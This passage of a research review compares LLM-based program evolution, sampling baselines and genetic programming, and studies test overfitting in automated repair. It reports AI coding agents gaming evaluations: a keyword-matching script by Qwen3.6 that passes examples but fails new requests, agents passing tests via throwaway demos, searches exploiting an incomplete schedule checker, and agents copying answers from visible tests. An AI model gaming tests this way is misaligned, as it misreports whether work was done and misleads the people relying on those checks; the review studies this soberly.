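The largest single gain came from removing a check. The kernel keeps a running total that it sometimes has to rescale, and version 19 checked at every step whether this was necessary, which made parallel threads wait for one another. Version 20 always rescales, multiplying by 1 when no change is needed, which also allowed the agent to use a faster way of keeping memory operations in order. Random mutation would have had to make both changes together by luck. The new version does more arithmetic, but its threads wait less, and it ran 8.1% faster on one type of attention and 1.6% faster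 on the other.

AVO saves a version only if it is correct and no slower than the current best. A rule like this would have blocked one route to EQU in the Avida experiment. The rule matters less for AVO because the agent can work through broken or slower versions before it saves anything. The agent can still get stuck, for example by alternating between fast kernels that are wrong and correct ones that are slow. A supervising process monitors for this and suggests new directions. Without the supervisor, the kernels from 24-hour runs took 88% longer to execute on one task and 48% longer on another. Removing the reference library made much less difference.

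Chen and colleagues also gave AVO and three older evolutionary systems equal time on three other kernel tasks. AVO's kernels were on average about 31% faster than the strongest competitor's. The researchers credit the agent for this gain, but AVO's runs may have used a larger LLM budget in the same time, which could explain part of the difference.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison of the same agent with and without a tool for running its own experiments between formal evaluations. The agent could not see the evaluator's test cases, so it had to invent its own. With all three LLMs tested, the agent with the tool wrote better programs for bin packing and a factory scheduling task, and these programs also did better on new cases not used in the search. In a separate test, the system recovered more of the true scientific equations from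 data than a genetic programming system did.

Populations may still be useful. When Chen and colleagues let eight AVO agents share their programs every four hours, the best kernel ran in 4% to 13% less time than the best from eight agents working separately. They describe this result as preliminary.

### Which edits raise the score

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of complete records from 121 runs, because a final score does not show how a search reached it. The runs used four evolutionary frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five LLMs and 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical problems and ten came from programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

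An LLM sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common was tuning, which changes numbers in the code without altering the method. The types most likely to raise the score were rarer. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the types using an odds ratio, which is the odds that an edit of one type raises the score divided by the odds for other edits.

| Type of edit | Example | Odds ratio | Number of edits |
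|---|---|---|---|
| External library | Bring in a numerical optimisation package | 3.58 | 104 |
| Efficiency | Find the largest items without sorting the whole list | 1.61 | 464 |
| Change of method | Replace a brute-force search with a formula | 1.55 | 1,075 |

If 20% of other edits raised the score, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 47% of library edits did. That odds ratio is the least reliable of the three. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the LLM's answers, and agreement was good overall but poor for external libraries, the only such category. Edits that add a library also often introduce a new method, so the library itself may not be what raised the score. Tuning was still about 1.3 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

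Few of the 100 iterations in each run led directly to the best program. The median chain of edits from the starting program to the best one was six steps long for mathematical tasks and four for contest tasks. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines that the LLM added were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same chain had deleted, usually about five iterations before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Restoring a line can be the right response to a bad edit, but restoring lines this often probably means that the LLM was repeating ideas that had already been discarded.

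Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and sent the same prompt to an LLM ten more times. The replies almost never reproduced the program that had set the best score, but their programs reached a median of 76% of its score. They conclude that the prompt makes the improvement broadly reproducible. The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion because it compares total scores, not improvements. If the parent program already had 80% of the best score, a reply that returned it unchanged would beat the median.

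One experiment on the mathematical tasks measured how much tuning alone could improve programs taken from partway through the runs. It adjusted only the numbers in 36 of these programs, using Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try. With just 24 evaluations per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36. In 15 cases, the tuned score was compared with the final score of the whole evolutionary run, and it matched or beat that score in 13. One program scored 0.886 after tuning, whereas its evolutionary run had ended at 0.521.

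This suggests that the later part of a mathematical run is often an inefficient way to choose numbers. It does not show that the search was unnecessary, because the search produced the programs that were tuned. A sensible procedure might use the LLM to find a method and then a conventional optimiser to choose the numbers.

The contests have public test cases and a private set that determines the official score, so the contest tasks can be used to test for overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of run and problem on the private tests. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised its private result by 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's changes raised its public score but lowered its private result by 1,610. Thirty combinations are too few to rank the frameworks.

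### The case for simpler methods

Random search did about as well as GenProg, and simple methods may also do about as well as these systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared them with two much simpler methods, neither of which favours high-scoring programs as parents. The first, independent sampling, asks an LLM for many programs and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs and shows the LLM a random selection of those that ran without error before it writes the next batch.

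Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The table gives some of the results, with AlphaEvolve's published figures for reference. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger. Higher is better in every row.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
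|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles in a unit square and maximise the sum of their radii | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible (Heilbronn problem) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Touch one sphere with as many equal spheres as possible in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

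Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems. In machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a specialised evolutionary system on six of ten tasks, but independent sampling beat it on only two.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that how people set up a problem matters more than the search method. For one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and every method they tested had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also matters. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with such advice, but in only one of three without it.

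There are two main replies to this objection. First, the comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and single runs are unreliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, the method that ranked last based on a single run ranked first based on the best of 40.

Second, some problems do benefit from a long series of improvements. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, looked for such problems. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. With equal token budgets, evolution scored at most 5% higher than independent sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem,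 it scored 23% to 28% higher.

Evolution's lead over independent sampling shrank only slightly when both had the same token budget. After Oved and colleagues removed invalid programs, evolution led by an average of 9% with equal numbers of attempts, where independent sampling used only a fraction of the tokens, and by 7% with equal tokens. This small difference doesn't support their claim that unequal budgets explain much of evolution's apparent advantage.

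A lead of a few per cent can still be valuable. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record was only 0.07% above the previous one, and on that task evolution led independent sampling by 1% to 4%. Oved and colleagues also regard their margins as lower bounds, because independent sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison while evolution had not.

For some tasks, the evidence favours keeping good programs and building on them, but not necessarily using islands and archives to do so. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new packing records for a total of $28, using a single Python script that keeps only the current best program and makes one LLM call per iteration.

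### When the evaluator measures the goal

Circle packing differs from most programming in a way that matters for all of these results. Suppose a program outputs a centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ for each of the 26 circles. The packing is valid if no radius is negative and

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair

The first line keeps the circles inside the square, and the second keeps them from overlapping. An evaluator can check all 26 circles and all 325 pairs. If every constraint holds, the sum of the radii is a proven lower bound on the largest possible sum, however strange the program that produced the packing. The program can be discarded once it has found the packing, because it never has to work on another input.

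The circle check tests everything that makes a packing valid, whereas a sorting function has to work on lists that nobody has tested. The check's false-pass rate β is therefore zero, and every packing that passes is valid, even if valid packings are extremely rare among the candidates. More searching can then only help, which is not true when β is above zero.

The evaluator has to be correct. Rounding errors could let circles overlap slightly. In the matrix work, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each candidate to integers or half-integers so that the result would be exact.

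A larger gap appeared in one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, ordering database transactions so that they finish quickly. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). The evaluator checked that the listed transactions were in a valid order, but not that all of them were listed. The ascending-order check for sorting functions has the same weakness, because an empty list passes it. The best complete schedules took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. In two of 40 runs of one method, the search found a program that scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. Its schedules took 46 units and scored 21,277. Once Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the method's lead over independent sampling fell from about 400% to 2%.

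Many evaluators are exact in one respect but rely on samples in another. AVO's evaluator measures a kernel's speed directly, but only for the input sizes it tries. It checks correctness by comparing the kernel's outputs with those of a trusted program. Chen and colleagues later timed the attention kernel on 80 combinations of settings, most of which the search had not used. The kernel was faster than cuDNN on 68 of them and about 10% faster on average, so the speed gain extended beyond the original benchmark. Correct outputs on those runs are further evidence that the kernel is correct, but they do not prove it.

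Random variation in scores causes a related problem. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design programs that answer mathematics contest questions through a series of LLM calls. The winning designs lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on a new set of questions, compared with about five for a simple design that asks an LLM several times and takes the most common answer. The winners' scores also fell when the researchers repeated the original measurements more times, because the search had partly selected designs that had scored well by chance.

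Even when an exact check is possible, someone has to decide what it should measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions.

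## Coding agents and test-based training compared with genetic programming

AlphaEvolve and similar systems keep a population of programs, as genetic programming does. Developers also use tests in three ways that need no population. An agent can repair its code after a test fails, software can pick the best of many sampled programs, or a training process can reward a model for writing code that passes. Tests help determine which programs survive in all three cases, but the effects last for very different lengths of time.

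### Three uses of tests without a population

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) points out that an LLM that answers in one go has only one chance to solve the task. A coding agent can run its code and try again. It usually works on a single version of the code, and its edits supply the variation. Selection is informal, in that the agent tends to keep an edit that makes more tests pass, revise or undo one that doesn't, and stop when they all pass. The files and the session text, including earlier edits and error messages, carry over from one attempt to the next. In PushGP, a child program inherits code from its parent but no record of what the parent got wrong.

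An agent that refines a single version can get stuck on a wrong idea. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) observes that passing more tests does not mean a search has reached the right repair. In its example, the search has to drop a flawed strategy and find one that accounts for duplicates. Its system therefore keeps several different repairs, grouped by how they behave on the tests.

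Choosing the best of many samples resembles a single generation of genetic programming. An LLM might write 100 programs for the same request, software runs them on the tests, and one that passes becomes the answer. The programs vary because the software picks tokens partly at random. Nothing carries over from one sample to the next. As the formula with π and β showed, drawing more samples makes a pass more likely without making the passing program more trustworthy.

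Reinforcement learning uses tests before the user makes any request. *SolidCoder* (2026) says that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, have advanced code generation with the help of training that uses the results of running code. In a simple version, the model writes several programs for a training task, and each earns a reward R of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Each program then changes the model's weights, its adjustable parameters, by

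η × (R − b) × ∇ log P(program | request)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step, b is the average reward on the task, and ∇ log P is the direction in which changing the weights raises the program's probability fastest. If two of eight programs pass, b is 0.25, so the update pushes the probability of each passing program up with a strength of 0.75 and that of each failing program down with a strength of 0.25. The programs vary, but selection acts on the model's tendency to write them, so developers can discard the programs afterwards and keep only the changed weights.

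Training on tests changes the same weights that the model uses to answer every other request. If the model passed by adding a special case for each test, training may make it do the same on other tasks, just as passing by finding general rules may make it look for general rules elsewhere. This doesn't happen in PushGP, where each run starts from new random programs, so a lookup table that wins one run has no effect on the next.

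An idealised example shows how such training could make a pass uninformative. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs for some task are correct, 7% are wrong but pass, and 63% fail, so π = 0.3 and β = 0.1. If training eliminates the failing programs and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged, 81% of the model's programs are then correct and 19% are wrong. The model is far more reliable, but all of its remaining mistakes pass, so β has risen to 1 and running the same tests again would filter out nothing. Real training will not preserve the proportions exactly. Iyengar's finding that a stronger model's mistakes passed more often fits this pattern, though it doesn't show that training on tests was the cause.

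The essay *Code as a Trained Output* compares an agent's work to the training of a neural network. The code corresponds to the weights, the tests to the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and the agent to a fixed optimiser that improves the code. This comparison is reasonable for one session, during which the model's weights stay the same, but incomplete over a longer period, because developers also use tests to train the agent's model.

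### The methods side by side

| | Genetic programming | Agent repairing its code | Best of many samples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A population, such as PushGP's 1,000 programs | Usually one working version | Separate programs for one request | Programs for many training tasks |
| Variation | Random changes to code | Edits by an LLM that has read the failures | Randomness in the LLM's output | The same randomness, in a model that changes as it trains |
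| Fitness | Errors on the tests | Test results and the agent's own judgement | Test results | A reward based on test results |
| Memory | The current population | The files and the text of the session | None | The model's weights |
| Stated goal | None beyond the tests | A request in words, often with the tests | A request in words | A task in words, though the reward depends on the tests |
| Evaluations | Up to 1.2 million programs in a full PushGP run | From a few test runs to hundreds | Often tens or hundreds of programs | Many programs for each of many tasks |

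The counts in the last row are a poor guide to how much compute each method uses. In the evolutionary runs that Oved and colleagues replayed, a single LLM proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task. A mutation in PushGP takes almost no compute, and most of the compute goes to running the mutated program. The table also leaves out the compute used to train an LLM.

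### Results on shared tasks

Researchers have compared language models with genetic programming on PSB1 and PSB2, the standard benchmarks for genetic programming. The first comparison, *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, gave each task's description to GitHub Copilot, an LLM coding assistant, and allowed it up to ten suggestions. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 PSB1 tasks and 15 of the 25 PSB2 tasks. Genetic programming had solved 25 and 17, but those counts include every task that any published system had solved in any run.

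Sobania, Petke and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis*, repeated the test with the June 2023 version of Copilot and 100 suggestions per task. The totals were again close. Copilot solved 26 tasks to PushGP's 25 on PSB1, and 20 to 17 on PSB2. However, Copilot was much more reliable, with a significantly higher success rate on 28 of the 54 tasks, while PushGP's was significantly higher on three. Copilot's first suggestion was correct on 31 tasks.

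For Fizz Buzz, the typical Copilot program had about 9 lines, compared with about 30 for a system that evolves Python. A hundred evolved programs all had different structures, while Copilot's hundred suggestions had 13 structures among them. This lack of variety matters when software chooses among samples, because similar programs are likely to share mistakes.

Sobania and colleagues warn that Copilot's training data may have included the exercises. They cite an experiment in which an LLM did notably worse on programming problems published after its training than on older ones. Some of Copilot's successes may therefore have come from memorized solutions.

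In these tests, Copilot received a description and genetic programming received examples. Hernandez and colleagues separated the effects of these inputs by giving GPT-4o the examples, the description or both. They did 100 runs for each task and condition. In each run, GPT-4o gave a single response and could not test its code, whereas PushGP could try 1.2 million programs. The table shows the number of successful runs on some of the PSB2 tasks, with 200 examples. The Mastermind task is to score a guess in the board game, and the Twitter task is to check the length of a tweet.

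| Task | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Spin Words | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Mastermind | 0 | 38 | 0 | 80 |
| Twitter | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Vector Distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks solved, of 25 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

The description helped GPT-4o greatly on Middle Character and Fuel Cost. With only the examples, GPT-4o had to guess the rule, and it guessed correctly less often than PushGP. On Coin Sums, GPT-4o failed every time with either the description or the examples alone but succeeded in 76 runs with both, probably because the examples settled details that the description left unclear. Cutting the number of examples from 200 to 50 reduced PushGP's total from 17 tasks to 14 but did not change GPT-4o's total when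 it had the description.

PushGP and GPT-4o with both kinds of information solved 23 of the 25 tasks between them, the most of any pair. PushGP solved five that GPT-4o never did, although on four of these no more than three of its runs succeeded. Neither solved Leaders or Vector Distance. Copilot had already solved these two in 67 and 79 of 100 attempts, respectively, so LLMs of the time could solve them. Differences in the prompts or in how the researchers checked the answers may explain the discrepancy.

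Allowing an LLM only one response is a severe limit, because its first attempt is often nearly right. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) describes SEIDR, a system built to address this "near-miss syndrome". An LLM drafts a set of programs, and the system runs them on example inputs and turns failures into instructions, such as to make sure that a certain input gives a certain output. The LLM then writes repaired versions. The system ranks the candidates, keeps the best and repeats the process until one passes every example, then checks that program on held-out tests.

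Grishina and colleagues tried ranking the programs by lexicase selection and by highest average score. They note that SEIDR is also a form of genetic programming, in which an LLM creates the first population and mutates it. SEIDR solved 20 PSB2 tasks in Python and 18 in C++ at least once across all the experiments. This is a more generous standard than Hernandez and colleagues' 100 runs under a single set of conditions, so the totals are not directly comparable.

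Evolution can also start from code that an LLM failed to get right. In *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Improvement for Large Language Models-Generated Code*, Pinna, Ravalico and colleagues (2025) tried two remedies on PSB2 tasks that an LLM had failed ten times. They either showed the LLM up to ten failed examples and asked for a rewrite, repeating this up to ten times, or evolved its code with a population of 200 for 100 generations. Evolution usually did better. With GPT-4 on Coin Sums, the typical evolved program passed 62% of the held-out tests, compared with 15% after rewriting. On Shopping List, though, the typical evolved program passed 0%, compared with 50% after rewriting.

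Pinna and colleagues conclude that LLMs rarely correct themselves effectively when shown failed tests. Their experiment only weakly supports this as a general claim. The LLM had at most 20 rewrites for each task, while evolution had ten runs with about 20,000 programs each. Even so, evolution rarely produced a program that passed every test.

The models in these comparisons are outdated, and current ones would very probably score higher. Newer experiments tend to compare LLM methods with one another and leave out traditional genetic programming. For example, Oved and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to repeat their comparison of evolution with independent sampling, and again found that evolution had a large lead on only one task. Their results with a third model showed that the size of the difference also depends on the model.

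All the comparisons with genetic programming measure how often a method finds a program that passes held-out tests. They don't report how often a program passed the tests used to select it but failed others, so a high success rate doesn't show whether language models repeat the old failures of genetic programming.

### The argument from precedent

*The artificial life lesson*, an essay on software that changes itself, follows the same kind of failure from early digital evolution through GenProg to modern reinforcement learning. The argument that genetic programming is a precedent for LLMs has four steps:

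1. Genetic programming and many LLM systems select programs by their test results.
2. Selection cannot separate programs that the tests score alike.
3. Genetic programming often found wrong programs that passed.
4. LLM systems should therefore be expected to do so too.

The claim that both select by tests is at least partly true of the three loops described above. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on GenProg, its creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say that tests remain the de facto standard for guiding and judging program repair, including repair by machine learning. But tests are rarely the only filter on an agent's work. The agent may reject a passing edit that looks wrong, and a programmer may read the code before accepting it. The claim is strongest for training runs that reward only passing the tests, and for agents whose work nobody reviews.

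Tests cannot distinguish between programs that produce identical test results. This matters more when many wrong programs share the top score. *Small but Mighty* (2026) used test suites to screen an agent's changes to its own code. The tests that came with the code rejected only 25.3% of the rewrites that changed its behaviour, and stronger generated suites rejected 59.9%, though not every change in behaviour is a mistake.

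A system can break a tie between programs by adding tests. In *BACE* (2026), when two programs pass the same test, an LLM writes a new test intended to expose a bug in the weaker program. The source of the programs also matters, as the formula with π and β showed.

GenProg is the main evidence that genetic programming often found wrong programs that passed their tests. Qi and colleagues reanalyzed its 110 plausible patches and found that only five were correct. Le Goues and colleagues argue that comparing patches with the developer's own fix can be too strict. For example, one GenProg patch for the directory server OpenLDAP limited a request's tag number to 127, which the developer's fix did not. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. Their point is fair, but a patch that stops gzip from decompressing files is still wrong.

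GenProg's failures are weaker evidence about evolution than they may appear to be, because RSRepair failed in similar ways without any selection between generations. For both systems, π was tiny because the search space contained very few correct programs, and β was large because the tests let many wrong ones through. The precedent applies to an LLM system to the extent that the system shares those two conditions, whether or not it uses evolution.

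The conclusion therefore follows only in a weak form. Le Goues and colleagues point out that someone can always construct a program that meets a partial specification but not the full one, so an LLM system that relies on tests can accept a wrong program. How often it will do so depends on π and β, which an LLM can raise or lower.

### Likely programs, stated purposes and visible tests

One objection to the argument is that an LLM starts from likely programs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, show how this makes a pass more informative. Let p₀(f) be the probability that a model gives to program f before it sees the tests, and suppose there are N tests with inputs drawn at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that passes all of them satisfies

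share of inputs on which f is wrong ≤ (ln(1/p₀(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N

A program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes N random tests with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). There are so many unlikely programs that some will pass by luck, so an unlikely program must pass more tests before we can trust it as much as a likely one.

With δ = 0.05, a program that passes 200 tests has a bound of about 6% of inputs if the model gives it a probability of one in 5,000, roughly that of the sorting function in the opening section. The bound is about 23% for a program that passes the same number of tests but is one of the 4 × 10^18 equally likely nine-item sequences for Fuel Cost.

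This advantage depends on how good the model's expectations are. Chan and Cotterell tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on Python functions with their names removed. The models saw examples but no description, and could ask for the outputs on further inputs. For every model, the behaviour it considered most likely was correct far less often than its stated probability implied. Chan and Cotterell's method reached at most 41.5% accuracy. They prove that an exact version of the method returns a wrong program only if the model favoured some wrong behaviour over the right one and no query ruled that behaviour out. A model might, for example, favour a sort that looks like a textbook version but loses duplicates.

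The models are small, but larger ones also lose much of this advantage when the task is unlike their training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested frontier models on five deliberately obscure programming languages, such as Brainfuck and Whitespace. In three of them, every model failed every task in eight attempts. That may no longer be a firm limit, since *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that cope with such languages through metaprogramming, writing programs that produce or transform other programs.

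An LLM can also read a written description of the task. On Middle Character, GPT-4o went from nine successes to 100 when the description replaced the examples, which is direct evidence of how much this helps. Genetic programming has to infer the intended behavior from the tests alone, so it has no information about anything they leave out. A sentence such as "reverse every word of five or more letters" covers inputs that no example includes. Descriptions can also be incomplete, as in Coin Sums.

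*The artificial life lesson* takes this further and argues that an LLM can grasp what the software is for. The essay calls the system proposing the changes "no longer mindless" because it can consider whether a change serves the purpose or only satisfies the measure. GenProg had no information about what gzip is for, including that it must decompress files. Any capable LLM has this information and would be unlikely to propose disabling decompression as a bug fix. This is the best reason to expect that crude deletions, which made up most of GenProg's plausible patches, will be rare in LLM systems.

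The main reply is that an LLM can also read the tests and reason about them. To build the lookup table that passes the five tests for x² + x + 1, genetic programming would have to find the entries by trial and error, and each additional test would make the table harder to complete. An agent that can open the test file could copy all five answers in one edit, and could copy 5,000 with little more effort by writing a short script. Adding more tests of the same kind is therefore a good defence against programs that pass by luck, but a poor one against programs copied from the tests.

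Chan and Cotterell's bound gives no protection here, because p₀ is the program's probability *before* the model sees the tests. A table of 5,000 particular answers would have had negligible probability then, so it could be wrong on every other input without violating the bound. The agent can also work out less obvious shortcuts. If it sees that a test checks only whether a program exits normally, as most of libtiff's did, it can infer that the program's output doesn't affect whether it passes.

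Access to the tests also makes the right solution easier to find. A message that a function returned [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2] shows that the function dropped a duplicate. An agent that knows the purpose of the code can then fix the rule, but it may still add a special case instead. Training influences that choice, and a reward that depends only on passing the tests is the same for both.

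## Overfitting: passing the visible tests and failing others

A program can be a real attempt at a task, pass every test that guided its development and still be wrong. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. A user reported that Django's administration pages displayed read-only JSON data in Python's notation, so {"foo": "bar"} appeared with single quotes. JSON is a text format that requires double quotes.

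One system wrote a patch from the bug report, and another wrote a test from the same report. The patch failed the test, so an LLM revised it until it passed. The revised patch then failed a test that neither system had seen, written by Django's developers for their own fix. The developers' test includes more kinds of data, including a value that JSON cannot represent and that Django should still show in Python's notation. A patch that shows a blank whenever the conversion to JSON fails would pass a test based on the report's example but fail the developers' test.

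### Overfitting and test gaming

The Django patch is a clear case of test overfitting because its code converts JSON values in general but gets some of them wrong. Test gaming, which includes disabling the tests, means passing without doing the task.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case of gaming in *AgentSWE*. They asked coding agents to build smaller AI agents for particular jobs, including answering business questions from a database. For that job, Qwen3.6 received two example requests and wrote a 2,073-line script that searches each request for phrases from the examples, such as "recognized net sales", and runs queries prepared for them. The script scored as high as 99 out of 100 on the examples. On six new requests it never produced a valid result, and five times it stopped within a hundredth of a second because it found none of the phrases.

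In a borderline case from the same study, two DeepSeek models each had to improve an agent that handles office tasks and similar work. They added separate instructions for each kind of task in the visible examples, and the agent chose among them by keyword. Specialised instructions are a normal way to improve an agent, and they would have helped if the new tasks had been similar enough to the old ones. The two agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible tasks but lost about 15 points each on new ones.

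Wang and colleagues class all of this as overfitting. Nobody can observe a model's intentions directly, so it is more practical to check whether the code contains a method that could work on new inputs. The office agents had one that worked badly, and the database script had none. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports behaviour closer to gaming. Agents that could run the tests passed them by building the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, leaving the requested library unused or missing.

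### Patches checked by generated tests

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often repairs to real software overfit, using tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source Python projects. A repair system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the system's patch: the tests that the developers added with their own fix, which the system does not see, and older tests of behaviour that should not change.

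New issues rarely come with a test, so many repair systems generate one from the issue text. For each of 449 issues, Ahmed and colleagues took a patch from one existing system, Agentless, and a test from another, e-Otter++. If the patch failed the test, an LLM had up to 15 rounds to fix the mismatch by changing the patch or the test. This loop had its own fitness function, which gave one third of the score for a test that failed on the old code, one third if it passed on the new code, and up to one third for its coverage of the changed lines. In most successful cases, the LLM changed only the patch.

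| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

The overfitting rate is the share of *passing* patches that are wrong, so it equals one minus the earlier measure, the share of passing programs that are correct.

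Most of the patches that refinement added were wrong, but there were too few of them to raise the overfitting rate much. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 patches newly passed the generated test, and 14 of them failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 failed. These samples are small, and the true share for Claude could be between about 40% and 80%, but even 40% would be well above the 21.8% for patches that passed without refinement.

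Eight of Claude's newly passing patches were correct, but one of them had already been correct before the loop changed it, and refinement broke two other correct patches. The net gain was only five of the 220 issues that entered the loop.

A patch that passes after refinement is less likely to be correct, for two possible reasons. First, refinement was used on issues where the initial patch and test disagreed. These issues were probably harder than average, which would lower π, the share of correct candidates. Second, the loop used the test results to write the next patch, which can raise β, the false-pass rate. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

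### Hiding the tests and revealing the real ones

If the LLM overfitted by reading the test and adding a special case for it, hiding the test should help. Ahmed and colleagues first hid the test but kept other hints, such as the line that probably contained the bug. They then removed those hints too, so the LLM was told little more than that its patch had failed.

| What the LLM received | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: new passes | Of these, wrong | GPT-4o: new passes | Of these, wrong |
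|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and the hints | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| The hints only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Neither | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Hiding information reduced the number of new passes but did not clearly change the proportion that were wrong. This suggests that copying from the test was not the main problem. An LLM that misunderstands the issue can produce a narrow fix without seeing the test, and a loop that stops at the first pass will keep that fix if it passes.

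Ahmed and colleagues also ran the loop with the developers' real tests in place of the generated ones. Of the patches that passed them, 5.8% of Claude's (13 of 223) and 11.3% of GPT-4o's (22 of 194) broke older behaviour that the project's other tests covered. These rates are much lower than 21.8% and 33.0%, but the comparison is not like for like. Once the LLM has used the developers' tests, they no longer give an independent check of whether the issue is fixed, and only the older tests remain held out. A patch that fits the developers' tests too narrowly would count as a success. The gain from revealing them was modest, with 14 more issues resolved for Claude, or about 3% of the 449. (The paper's totals are inconsistent, since the text gives 243 resolved issues and a table gives 210.)

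This experiment resembles the one in which Smith and colleagues gave GenProg one test suite and checked its patches with another. The LLMs did far better than GenProg, and on much larger programs, but some of their patches also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Both studies depend on the hidden tests being right, and some of the 50 patches that failed them may have been correct.

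### How benchmark tests misjudge patches

SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote to check their own fixes. A test can be good for that purpose without rejecting every wrong fix or accepting every right one.

One Django task asked for a change in how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it in case someone has stored it as a number such as 12345. Their test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 wrong patches by AI agents that left out the conversion and still passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, in which a change to one function required a matching change in a second function that processes web links. A patch without the second change passed because the tests checked only the first function.

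Yu and colleagues measured how common such patches are by strengthening the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had selected for quality. An LLM wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests did not run, then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the developers' fix and added tests to catch any that still passed. The 30 highest-ranked systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so it lost about 21% of its passes, slightly more than the average.

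*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which a lower share of passing patches, 7.8% on average, was wrong. The studies used different patches and different checks, so the difference does not show that patches got worse. Wu, Feng and colleagues decline to pool such rates for this reason in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). They also warn that added tests can reject valid alternatives. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct differed from the developers' code. Yu and colleagues had an LLM look for tests that were too specific to the developers' fix and loosen them, but some of the 2,184 rejections may still be mistakes.

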